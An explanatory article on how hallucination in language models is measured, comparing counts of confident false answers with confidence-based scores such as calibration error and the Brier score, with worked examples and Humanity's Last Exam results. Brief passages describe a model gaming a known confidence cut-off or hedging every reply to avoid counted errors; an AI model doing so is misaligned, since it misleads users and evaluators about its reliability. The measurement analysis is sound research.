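# Measuring hallucination in language models by confident false answers instead of average confidence

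## Answers, confidence and abstention

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece from the likely continuations of the text so far. It will produce a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not its training gave it grounds for one. Researchers usually call a false answer of this kind a hallucination, and they measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for grading the replies. Some researchers count the falsehoods that a model states as fact, while others measure how confident the model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The two approaches can rank the same models in opposite orders.

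### One question and four replies

Take the question "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" There was, as far as anyone can tell, no such strike. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up the name by recombining parts of the names of real events. They kept it because an exact search of Dolma, a collection of web pages, books and papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), found no match. A model might reply in any of these ways:

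- "It began in March 1921."
- "I'm not certain, but I think it was in 1921."
- "I don't know."
- "I know of no strike by that name, and it may never have happened."

The flat "March 1921" is a *confident assertion* because it gives the requested fact without signalling doubt. If the model attaches a probability to its answer, the tester can instead count the answer as confident when that probability reaches a chosen cut-off. "I think it was in 1921" is a *hedged answer*, which gives a specific fact but warns that it may be wrong. Both are *fabrications* because they make specific claims about something that does not exist. The term also covers claims about real things for which the model has no basis. The replies that give no date are *abstentions*. Some papers call them refusals, but that word also covers turning down harmful requests.

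Hedged answers are hard to classify, and researchers treat them differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly enough to include replies that communicate "uncertainty or caveats", so "I think it was in 1921" might count as an abstention. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups abstentions and low-confidence answers together as expressed uncertainty and calls only the remaining errors hallucinations. By contrast, the grading instructions in *SimpleVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if it contains "might be". *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts every answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination, and records the model's certainty separately.

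Abstentions can also mislead. "No exact date survives for the Dock Hill strike" withholds the date but still implies that the strike happened. Jung and Gonen have a label for such replies but count them as abstentions in their main score. They also read 64 abstentions and found false or invented information about related matters in 11 of them.

### Four things called confidence

So far "confident" has described how an answer reads. Researchers also use the word for three other quantities, and much of the disagreement about scoring arises because they mean different ones.

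One measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a tester with access to these numbers can look up the ones for the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, combine them with a geometric mean, so that an answer does not score low merely for being long. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 give (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6)^(1/3), or about 0.65. The method takes little extra computation, but companies that sell access to their models usually hide the probabilities. It also measures how likely the words are at that place in the text, which is not quite the same as how likely they are to be true.

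Kim and Kang show that a model's token scores can change greatly while its accuracy stays the same. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they kept each model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, fixed and changed only the text before the answers. The token score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability.

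That prompt also shows the second way to measure confidence, which is to ask the model for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its best guess is correct. This number is the model's *stated confidence*, and the average over a set of questions is its *mean confidence*. Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, but the number is only more text from the same model, and it tends to be too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports mean stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence in the token probabilities for the same questions. One of the models in that audit was the small Gemma-3-4B, which was right about 16% of the time, so stronger models may well show a narrower gap.

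Most people never ask a model how confident it is as a number, so they have to judge from its wording. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had models state the same fact with varying confidence. For example, a model could write that the pianist Ken Noda "was exactly 20" when the Reagans invited him to the White House, that it was "pretty sure" he was 20, that 20 was its "best guess", or that he "could have been 20". The researchers paid people to rate the confidence of such sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small program on the ratings to turn hedges into numbers. Readers' ratings differ a good deal, and the researchers say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably get 30% or 70%.

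Finally, a tester can ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample extra replies, have a second model judge which of them contradict a given sentence of the original answer, and subtract the contradicting fraction from one. If 3 replies out of 10 contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.7. This takes many times as much computing as a single answer, and answers that agree can still be false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports errors that recur in the same form across different settings, and a model that has firmly learned a wrong date may give it ten times out of ten.

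The four measures of confidence can disagree. "1921" and "in the spring of 1921" are different strings of tokens, so each takes probability from the other, even though a judge of agreement would treat them as the same answer. How confident the wording sounds depends heavily on the model's habits and instructions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that, when asked for the title of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A reader would think the model was sure from its wording, but would conclude from comparing the three replies that it didn't know the title.

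Tao and colleagues computed the *calibration error* of all four measures for gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. It was 0.69 for token probabilities, 0.66 for wording, 0.56 for stated numbers and 0.34 for agreement. An instruction can change the result about as much as the choice of measure does. When the researchers told another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hedge if it was unsure, the calibration error of its wording on the same questions fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Calling a model overconfident is therefore not very informative without specifying the type of confidence and how it was obtained.

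### Three kinds of test question

Whether a reply is good depends on the question and sometimes on the model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes the kind of question being asked from the reason a particular model cannot answer it.

Some test questions are answerable but obscure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A model should give the figure if it has it and abstain otherwise. Abstaining is honest, but it leaves the user without an answer that could be found in the right table. An answer of "28.0" is wrong. "25" is accurate but too coarse, so Jackson and colleagues grade it as partially correct.

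Other questions have no answer that anyone could give, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. The model should reply that nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues describe these as questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even if the asker supplied more detail. They distinguish these from questions that merely lack a detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the asker has not mentioned the dog's weight. In that case, the model should ask for the weight.

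The strike in the Dock Hill question is invented, and the best reply is that it does not seem to have happened. "I don't know" is safe but doesn't correct the false belief. Testers like invented entities because they need no answer key. Any information about the strike is false, and Jung and Gonen grade accordingly. But testers must be sure that the entity is invented, and Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a search without a match cannot guarantee this. Another of their names, "Battle for Wagner", is close to that of a real event, the fighting at Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863. Asking whether the user meant Fort Wagner would be a good reply, and Jung and Gonen count a reply that assumes a typing error and offers an alternative as a form of abstention.

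A model that abstained on every question would get full marks on the Caesar question and a respectable result on Dock Hill. Only the obscure, answerable questions show the drawback of always abstaining, so a benchmark made up entirely of questions that are unanswerable or about invented things cannot distinguish a careful model from a useless one.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 obscure but answerable questions. It answers 40 correctly, gives 20 wrong answers without hedging and 10 wrong answers with a hedge, and abstains on the remaining 30. How often does it hallucinate?

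The *confident-error rate* is the share of questions on which the model confidently asserts something false. The numerator is 20, but the tester still has to choose a denominator and decide whether to count the 10 hedged errors too.

| What counts as an error | Out of all 100 questions | Out of the 60 without a correct answer | Out of the 70 that the model attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors only (20) | 20% | 33% | 29% |
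| Confident and hedged errors (30) | 30% | 50% | 43% |

Published benchmarks fall into several of these cells but give their measures much the same name. OpenAI's hallucination rate divides errors by all questions, which would give 30% here. Jackson and colleagues divide incorrect answers by the sum of partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, which gives 50%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the total when it checks whether a reply describes the right entity at all; the same rule would give 43% here. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of healthcare assistants, divides the incorrect answers that contain no refusal by all incorrect answers. That ratio would always be 100% unless refusals also counted as incorrect, so the result here is presumably 50% as well.

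A single source may define hallucination one way and count it another. OpenAI defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", which fits the upper row of the table. However, its figures come from sorting replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Only replies with no specific answer count as abstentions, so a wrong guess is an error even if it is hedged. These categories follow the grades in the SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which are correct, incorrect and not attempted. That paper also has no separate grade for wrong answers that express doubt.

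Moving the hedged errors changes the denominator too. If a tester follows the broad definition and files those 10 replies as abstentions, the model has attempted only 60 questions, and its confident-error rate among attempts rises from 29% to 33% although it has not said a word differently. (This assumes that it gave all 40 correct answers without a hedge.)

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model gets 70 questions right, gets 18 wrong with full confidence, and abstains on 12. It has a slightly lower rate of confident errors than the first model over all questions (18% against 20%) and a lower rate over attempted questions (20% against 29%). But it gave confident wrong answers to 18 of the 30 questions it failed to answer correctly, which is 60%, against 33% for the first model. A user who wants to know how often a falsehood will turn up should divide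 by all questions, and one deciding whether to trust a given answer should divide by attempts. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves when it does not have the answer should divide by the questions it failed to answer correctly. All three rates are useful, but readers can't tell which one a bare "hallucination rate" refers to.

Even if testers agree on the denominator, the larger dispute remains over whether the score should count false assertions or measure the confidence attached to them. Counting false assertions takes little more than the tallies above and a rule for telling a hedge from an assertion. To score confidence, a tester needs a confidence value for each of the 70 answers, obtained in one of the four ways, and a policy for the 30 abstentions. Tao and colleagues, for instance, give abstentions a confidence of zero when they test whether confidence separates right answers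 from wrong ones, but leave them out when they compute calibration error.

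## The view that only confident falsehoods are hallucinations

One way to decide what a score should count is to define "hallucination" narrowly, as a confident assertion of something false. On this view, a false guess expressed with doubt is still an error, but a different kind that testers should report separately. Kim and colleagues defend this view at length and try to base a measurement on it.

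Their argument starts from the common description of a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They take "plausible" to mean confident rather than fluent, because almost everything a current model writes is fluent, so requiring fluency would exclude almost nothing. They call a reply confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. If both dates are false, "It began in March 1921" is more dangerous than "I'm not certain, but I think it was in 1921", because only the second gives the reader a cue to check the date. An error rate that counts both kinds of reply together doesn't show how many of a model's errors are the more dangerous kind.

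Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reach much the same definition through a different argument in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Suppose a model has 100 answers, is 60% confident in each, and is right about 60 of them. If every falsehood counts as a hallucination, the model can avoid hallucinating only by withholding all 100 answers, because it can't tell which 40 are wrong. Under the definition that counts only confident falsehoods, it can give all 100 with a hedge, so the user gets the 60 correct answers and a warning that any of the 100 may be wrong. Yona and colleagues regard a hedged error as a hypothesis, and they compare the model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from one she is still testing.

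The 40 false answers are still false under this definition, even though they no longer count as hallucinations. The distinction is useful only if people treat a hedged falsehood differently from one stated with confidence.

### Whether readers heed the warning

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the opening words of a model's reply, like "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. They never saw an answer, so only the wording could influence their choice. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely less on a model when it hedges, and that they rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one. The second finding supports Kim and colleagues' decision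 to count a plain statement as confident even without a word like "definitely". But the effect of the wording varies by language. The same speakers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, where hedging is routine, than its English translation.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner and could accept or reject what it offered at each turn. When the experimenters put hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns fell only from 79% to 74%, which is not a significant change. This is about as strong a result in favor of the strict view as one could expect.

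No real model can locate its errors perfectly. When the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty, 69% of its hedges were on errors. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the errors it hedged, but it also fell from 87% to 49% for the correct turns it hedged by mistake. For the errors it didn't hedge, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%. The differences between this condition and the one without hedges were not significant, so they are only suggestive. If the increase is real, hedging some errors makes the remaining ones look safer.

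The argument also assumes that a warning leads people to check, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with AI help, the effect depended on how the system displayed its uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations an answer asserted led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. These displays differ from a sentence beginning "I'm not certain", so the result doesn't refute Kim and colleagues. But readers may well be less willing to accept a hedged answer and still not look it up.

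### What researchers mean by the word

Kim and colleagues examined whether researchers already use "hallucination" in the strict sense. They audited all 91 text-based papers with the word in their title from five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2021 and 2025. In 32 of them (35%), "hallucination" meant a confident or plausible error. In 36 it meant any factual error, regardless of confidence. In 19 it meant output that departed from a source document, and in the other 4 it meant output that contradicted itself.

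Kim and colleagues also checked whether researchers had treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. They found that researchers had done so in 23% of papers, excluding those whose definition concerned source documents or self-contradiction. This figure includes papers in which the researchers acknowledged the difference without acting on it, so the share who acted on it is smaller. In the 32 audited papers with the strict definition, researchers at least acknowledged the difference in 15, used uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination in 7, and treated all wrong outputs alike in 10. More than half of those who adopted the strict definition therefore did not apply it in their methods.

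Kim and colleagues found a similar gap when they surveyed 24 first authors on hallucination papers. 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues collected the answers before telling anyone their hypotheses, which removes one source of bias.

The near-unanimous response shows that researchers dislike confusing hallucination with uncertainty, but not that they support the strict definition. Someone who thinks every false claim is a hallucination, hedged or not, could also agree that hallucination and uncertainty are different things. The question also covered both the uncertainty a model expresses and the uncertainty a tester estimates, and the sample of 24 people was small.

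### Asking the same question many ways

Kim and colleagues divide hallucinations further, according to whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Their test is to ask again in other ways without giving any hints:

1. The tester asks the question in its original wording. If the reply is correct, the question needs no error label.
2. The tester asks 30 paraphrases of the question.
3. Each paraphrase goes out under several instructions. Three of them demand a short answer and nothing else. An optional fourth asks for the most likely answer but tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
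4. The tester repeats all this under five decoding settings, which govern how the model picks its tokens. One setting always takes the most probable token, and the other four allow varying amounts of chance.

Combining thirty paraphrases with three instructions and five settings gives 450 conditions for a single question, or 600 with the fourth instruction. The question gets one label based on all the replies. In the table, c is any condition, including the original prompt, and r(c) is the model's reply under it. "Correct" equals 1 if the reply is correct, and "unc" equals 1 if it expresses uncertainty; otherwise each equals 0.

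| Label, if the original reply was not correct | Formal condition | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | for some c, correct(r(c)) = 1 | Yes |
| Expressed uncertainty | for every c, correct(r(c)) = 0; for some c, unc(r(c)) = 1 | No |
| Confabulation | for every c, correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0 | Yes |

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often answer "two", even though they know that Noah built it. Similarly, the model gives a wrong answer to one wording of a question but can give the right answer to another. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false stories with which some patients fill gaps in their memory. Here it means that no condition produced either a right answer or an expression of doubt. Rewording the question or changing a setting might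 fix a semantic illusion, while fixing a confabulation probably requires new information. Of the 91 papers in the audit, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and in most of those the researchers had never tried rephrasing.

Running hundreds of conditions per question would deter most testers, so Kim and colleagues tested how few were enough. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set of 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match). The labels were also more stable than the wording, agreeing 85% of the time across Llama's decoding settings, while the text was identical only 34% of the time.

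A single correct reply is enough to make a question a semantic illusion. On the median question with that label, Gemma was right on 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five) and Llama on 13% (about four). Kim and colleagues confirmed that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. A model that names a different decade each time will eventually name the right one. Testing more conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the share of questions whose answers the model cannot reach.

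### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues applied the labels to errors by two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The models had to answer without documents or a search engine. The researchers labelled the errors twice, once with the three answer-only instructions and once with the "I don't know" instruction added.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" invited |
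|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

When an instruction allowed models to express uncertainty, the share of semantic illusions hardly changed, but nearly all the confabulations became expressions of uncertainty. On most questions that a model had previously answered wrongly every time with no sign of doubt, it now expressed uncertainty at least once. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to signal doubt, since they seem able to. It also means that the confabulation rate depends heavily on which responses the tester allows.

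Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some compare repeated answers, some read the model's internal activity, and others bring in outside facts. Seven of the detectors rely on uncertainty, and the team wanted to know which errors they catch. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means a likely hallucination. Replies that expressed uncertainty averaged 0.61 with the answer-only labels and 0.57 with the second set. Confabulations averaged 0.54 and 0.42, and semantic illusions 0.43 and 0.42. On the strict view this is backwards, because the replies that expressed uncertainty scored highest and are not hallucinations.

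The detectors missed 34.2% of confabulations under the answer-only labels and 50.4% under the second set. They saw only the original question each time, so the increase came from the change in labels. The invitation had moved the questions on which a model could be brought to doubt out of the confabulation group, and those are the questions on which a detector that looks for uncertainty has the best chance. A small set of errors with little uncertainty to detect remained. The 50.4% is an average over seven methods with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so some methods did far better than others.

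Correcting these errors was even harder. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Detectors that used the model's internal activity were better at finding confabulations than detectors that used its words, as one would expect if the words contain no sign of doubt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* likewise reports that existing remedies have limited effect on errors a model makes with high certainty.

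### Where the labels depart from what the user saw

The argument for the strict view is about a reader who sees one answer, but the labels describe how a model answers a question across hundreds of conditions. Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model replies "1921" without hedging. The correct year is 1934. A tester asks the same question under the other conditions, and the model gives a wrong year in all but one, where it says "I don't know". The formal rule labels the question "expressed uncertainty", so it does not count as a hallucination, even though the user got a false answer with no sign that it needed checking.

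This affects a large share of the results. Of 100 questions that the models failed to answer correctly in their original wording, 98 are hallucinations under the answer-only labels (36 confabulations and 62 semantic illusions), but only 68 are under the second set. If both sets of labels cover the same questions, as the description implies, the replies to the original wording are identical in both cases, so the drop of 30 reflects no change in what a user would have read.

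It also complicates the finding about detectors. A question cannot move from semantic illusion to expressed uncertainty, because the earlier correct reply still counts. So about 30 of the 32 questions with expressed uncertainty in the second set must have been confabulations in the first, which means the model also gave a wrong, unhedged reply to the original prompt. The detectors received that prompt, not the invitation to say "I don't know". A detector that flagged the unhedged "1921" would therefore have caught a confident falsehood, as a user would want, yet Kim and colleagues treat a high score on these questions as a failure.

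The formal rule can also err in the other direction, by counting an honest abstention as a hallucination. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the original reply was not correct and a correct one exists, so the question becomes a semantic illusion and counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues' verbal description of semantic illusions calls them incorrect answers, so they may not have intended this, but the condition as written permits it.

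Their general definition and their appendix also differ on what counts as expressing uncertainty. The definition includes hedged answers as well as abstentions, but the appendix counts only an explicit refusal or a stated confidence of zero. A wrong date with a stated confidence of 10% would therefore be a committed error. They reply, in effect, that this matters little because the models rarely gave low confidence scores to wrong answers, and the scores added little to what the wording of the answers conveyed.

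These points don't weaken the argument that an unmarked error is the more dangerous kind, but they do mean that the rate from these labels doesn't measure how often a user meets a confident falsehood. A tester who wants that rate can grade the original reply by its own wording and use the paraphrases only to check whether the model could have done better.

Simhi and colleagues do something close to this, although they measure certainty from the model's outputs rather than its wording. They look for cases where the model has learned the correct answer but gives a wrong one to a naturally worded prompt, with certainty above a threshold. Because they measure certainty in the wrong answer itself, that answer still counts if the model expresses doubt elsewhere. They found such cases in every kind of model they examined, including larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

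The two models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment are small, with 8 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three others, including a Gemma model with 27 billion, were used only to check how many paraphrases are enough. Larger models may answer "I don't know" more often without being invited to, or may be more likely to repeat a wrong answer despite the invitation, so the drop from 36% to 4% could be quite different for them.

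### A definition without confidence

Other researchers leave confidence out of the definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, start from a reference world, which is the source the tester chooses as the standard of truth, such as a document, a database or the state of a chess game. The tester splits an output into separate claims and checks each one against that source. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim that the user can observe is false. "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023" is a hallucination however sure the model was, because the winner was Jon Fosse.

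Liu and colleagues respond directly to those who regard hallucination as a problem of confidence. They imagine a model that is operating a web page, but whose internal picture of the page omits the "Submit" button. If the model is well calibrated, it will express uncertainty about how to proceed. It avoids a false assertion, but the task still fails because the picture was wrong. The example fairly shows that a model can express its uncertainty accurately and still lack the knowledge it needs. But it is a weak objection to the strict definition, since Liu and colleagues accept that the cautious model avoids a hallucination. Yona and colleagues would agree that expressing uncertainty isn't enough, as they want developers to keep adding to models' knowledge.

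The two sides also disagree less about hedged answers than their definitions suggest. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count "I think it was in 1921" as a hallucination. They say a tester should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true", and they exclude the hedged version from their framework unless the model makes it testable, for instance by saying "70% likely". They also admit that hedged claims may need their own rules.

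Researchers disagree more sharply about a model that is unsure but has learned to sound certain. Kim and colleagues, like Yona and colleagues, treat a falsehood that such a model states without hedging as a clear case of hallucination. Liu and colleagues class it as an error of incentives and reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a faulty picture of the world. Yet their formal condition depends only on whether an observable claim is false, so the bluff meets it. The formal condition is easier to apply for a tester who can see only the output, because it requires no judgement about whether the model was bluffing.

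### A model that hedges everything

If only confident falsehoods count as hallucinations, a model can get a perfect score by adding "but I may be wrong" to every reply. All its errors then count as hypotheses, and users can't tell which answers to check. Yona and colleagues raise this problem themselves and propose that hedges match the model's internal uncertainty about each answer. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. A model can in principle meet this requirement without knowing which of its answers are true, because the requirement is about the model's own state.

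*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, asked once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were and recorded only unprompted hedges. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, with individual models ranging from 60.8% to 82.5%. The error rate on attempted answers was about 44% counting every error and about 33% counting only unhedged ones.

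Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors. When the detail was missing, models were guessing which chief the question meant, yet they hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% when the detail was there. That difference could be due to chance.

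Training models to hedge more would not necessarily fix this. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to sound uncertain without tracking its actual uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. They also consider the commercial objection that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. They reply that a hedge can apply to just a single date or line of code. Even a model that hedged perfectly by their standard would make some confident errors, because it would sometimes be sure of something false. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and still count them as hallucinations, which only better knowledge can remove.

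## The view that confidence itself should be scored, and what averages hide

To count confident falsehoods, a tester has to set a confidence threshold. If a model gives a probability with each answer and the threshold is 80%, a false date counts as a hallucination at 81% but not at 79%, although hardly any reader would treat the two differently. Some researchers avoid the threshold by scoring the probabilities directly.

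Their main argument is that a yes-or-no count throws away information that users need. Suppose a model answers 100 obscure questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |

At an 80% cut-off, the confident-error rate is 4 out of 100 questions, and it would still be 4 if the other 60 answers were all correct or all wrong. The full table is more useful because readers can choose their own level of risk instead of relying on the tester's cut-off. Someone writing a pub quiz could take every answer at 60% or above and accept 16 mistakes in 70. A nurse checking a dose could take only the answers at 90%, with 4 mistakes in 40, or decide that this is still too many and look everything up.

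This works only if the probabilities are accurate, as they are in the table, where the model is right on 90% of the answers it gives at 90%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a stricter requirement, that for every probability t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. A forecaster can meet the minimal requirement and still get individual days badly wrong, which a score based on averages can miss.

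### Mean confidence, calibration error and the Brier score

Let pᵢ be the confidence that a model states for answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For n answers, mean confidence is simply

(1/n) Σ pᵢ

which is 60% for the table above. The formula does not contain yᵢ, so mean confidence alone cannot show whether the answers are any good. It is informative only beside the accuracy, or on a test where the tester already knows that every specific answer must be false.

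For calibration error, let wₖ be the share of all answers that fall into the k-th group of similar confidence, cₖ the group's average confidence and aₖ the share of its answers that are correct. The error has two common forms:

- Mean calibration error: Σ wₖ |cₖ − aₖ|
- Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error: √( Σ wₖ (cₖ − aₖ)² )

Because the RMS form squares the gaps before averaging them, a few large gaps raise it more than many small ones. Both forms are zero for the model in the table.

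The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no groups. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A correct answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence adds 0.81. The model in the table scores 0.156.

A second model could give the same 100 answers but write 60% beside each one. Its mean confidence would again be 60%, and its calibration error would again be zero, since 60% of its answers are right. But the nurse couldn't use the probabilities to filter the answers, because they are all the same. Only the Brier score, at 0.24, would differ from the first model's.

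Suppose every answer in a group has confidence c and a fraction a are correct. The group's Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when the answers in the group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. To get a low Brier score, a model therefore needs to give accurate probabilities and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

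The Brier score is also hard to game, because the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.60 for stating 0%. A count of confident errors can be gamed if the cut-off is known. The model in the table could state 79% for every answer, which would reduce its confident-error rate at an 80% cut-off to zero but raise its Brier score from 0.156 to about 0.28.

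### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a prominent benchmark that publishes a calibration error beside accuracy. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe its 2,500 questions, which came from nearly 1,000 experts and lean heavily towards mathematics and science. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscle supports.

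The instructions tell the model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, picks out the answer and the confidence and judges whether the answer matches the reference. Phan and colleagues then compute the RMS calibration error.

If a reply states no confidence, o3-mini is instructed to enter 100. An "I don't know" without a number is therefore counted as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. This is an odd way to treat the most cautious reply available, though it may seldom matter because a model that follows the format can write 0% instead.

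GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89%. For o1, the figures were 8.0% and 83%. Phan and colleagues conclude that models often give wrong answers with high confidence and fail to recognize questions beyond their ability. The organizers make a stronger claim on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, where they describe calibration errors above 80%, paired with accuracy below 10%, as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination" in all the models they had measured at first publication.

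The arithmetic supports their claim for those early models. Suppose all of GPT-4o's answers were wrong. Its calibration error then depends only on its stated confidences, and an error of 0.89 means that the average of their squares is at least 0.89², or about 0.79. If only 40% of the answers had a confidence of 80% or more, that average could be at most 0.4 × 1² + 0.6 × 0.8², which is 0.784. So more than 40% of its answers must have been false and given with at least 80% confidence. Allowing for the 2.7% that it got right lowers this minimum to just under 40%.

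A high calibration error is weaker evidence of overconfidence when accuracy is higher. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, last updated on 17 September 2026, the most accurate model scores 54.8% and has a calibration error of 39%. The model would have a calibration error of about 39% if it had written 94% confidence beside every answer, but also if it had written 16%, in which case it would have made no confident errors. Given how earlier models behaved, overconfidence is much more likely, but the two published figures don't rule out underconfidence.

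Changes in calibration error over time are also easy to misread. A model that wrote 100% beside every answer would have a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy, so its error would fall as its accuracy rose, even though it still wrote 100% beside every wrong answer. The last column below gives 100% minus each model's accuracy for comparison. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results for the named 2026 models as of 1 May.

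| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always wrote 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Highest accuracy, September 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

From GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, calibration error fell by 38 points and accuracy rose by 44. For a model that always claimed certainty, that rise in accuracy alone would have cut calibration error by 44 points, so the 38-point fall does not by itself show a gain in self-knowledge. GPT-5's calibration error, by contrast, is well below the figure in its last column, so its stated probabilities must have contained more doubt.

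Calibration error can distinguish models with nearly the same accuracy. The second-place model on the September leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but its calibration error is 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. That makes it the better choice for anyone who plans to use the models' stated probabilities.

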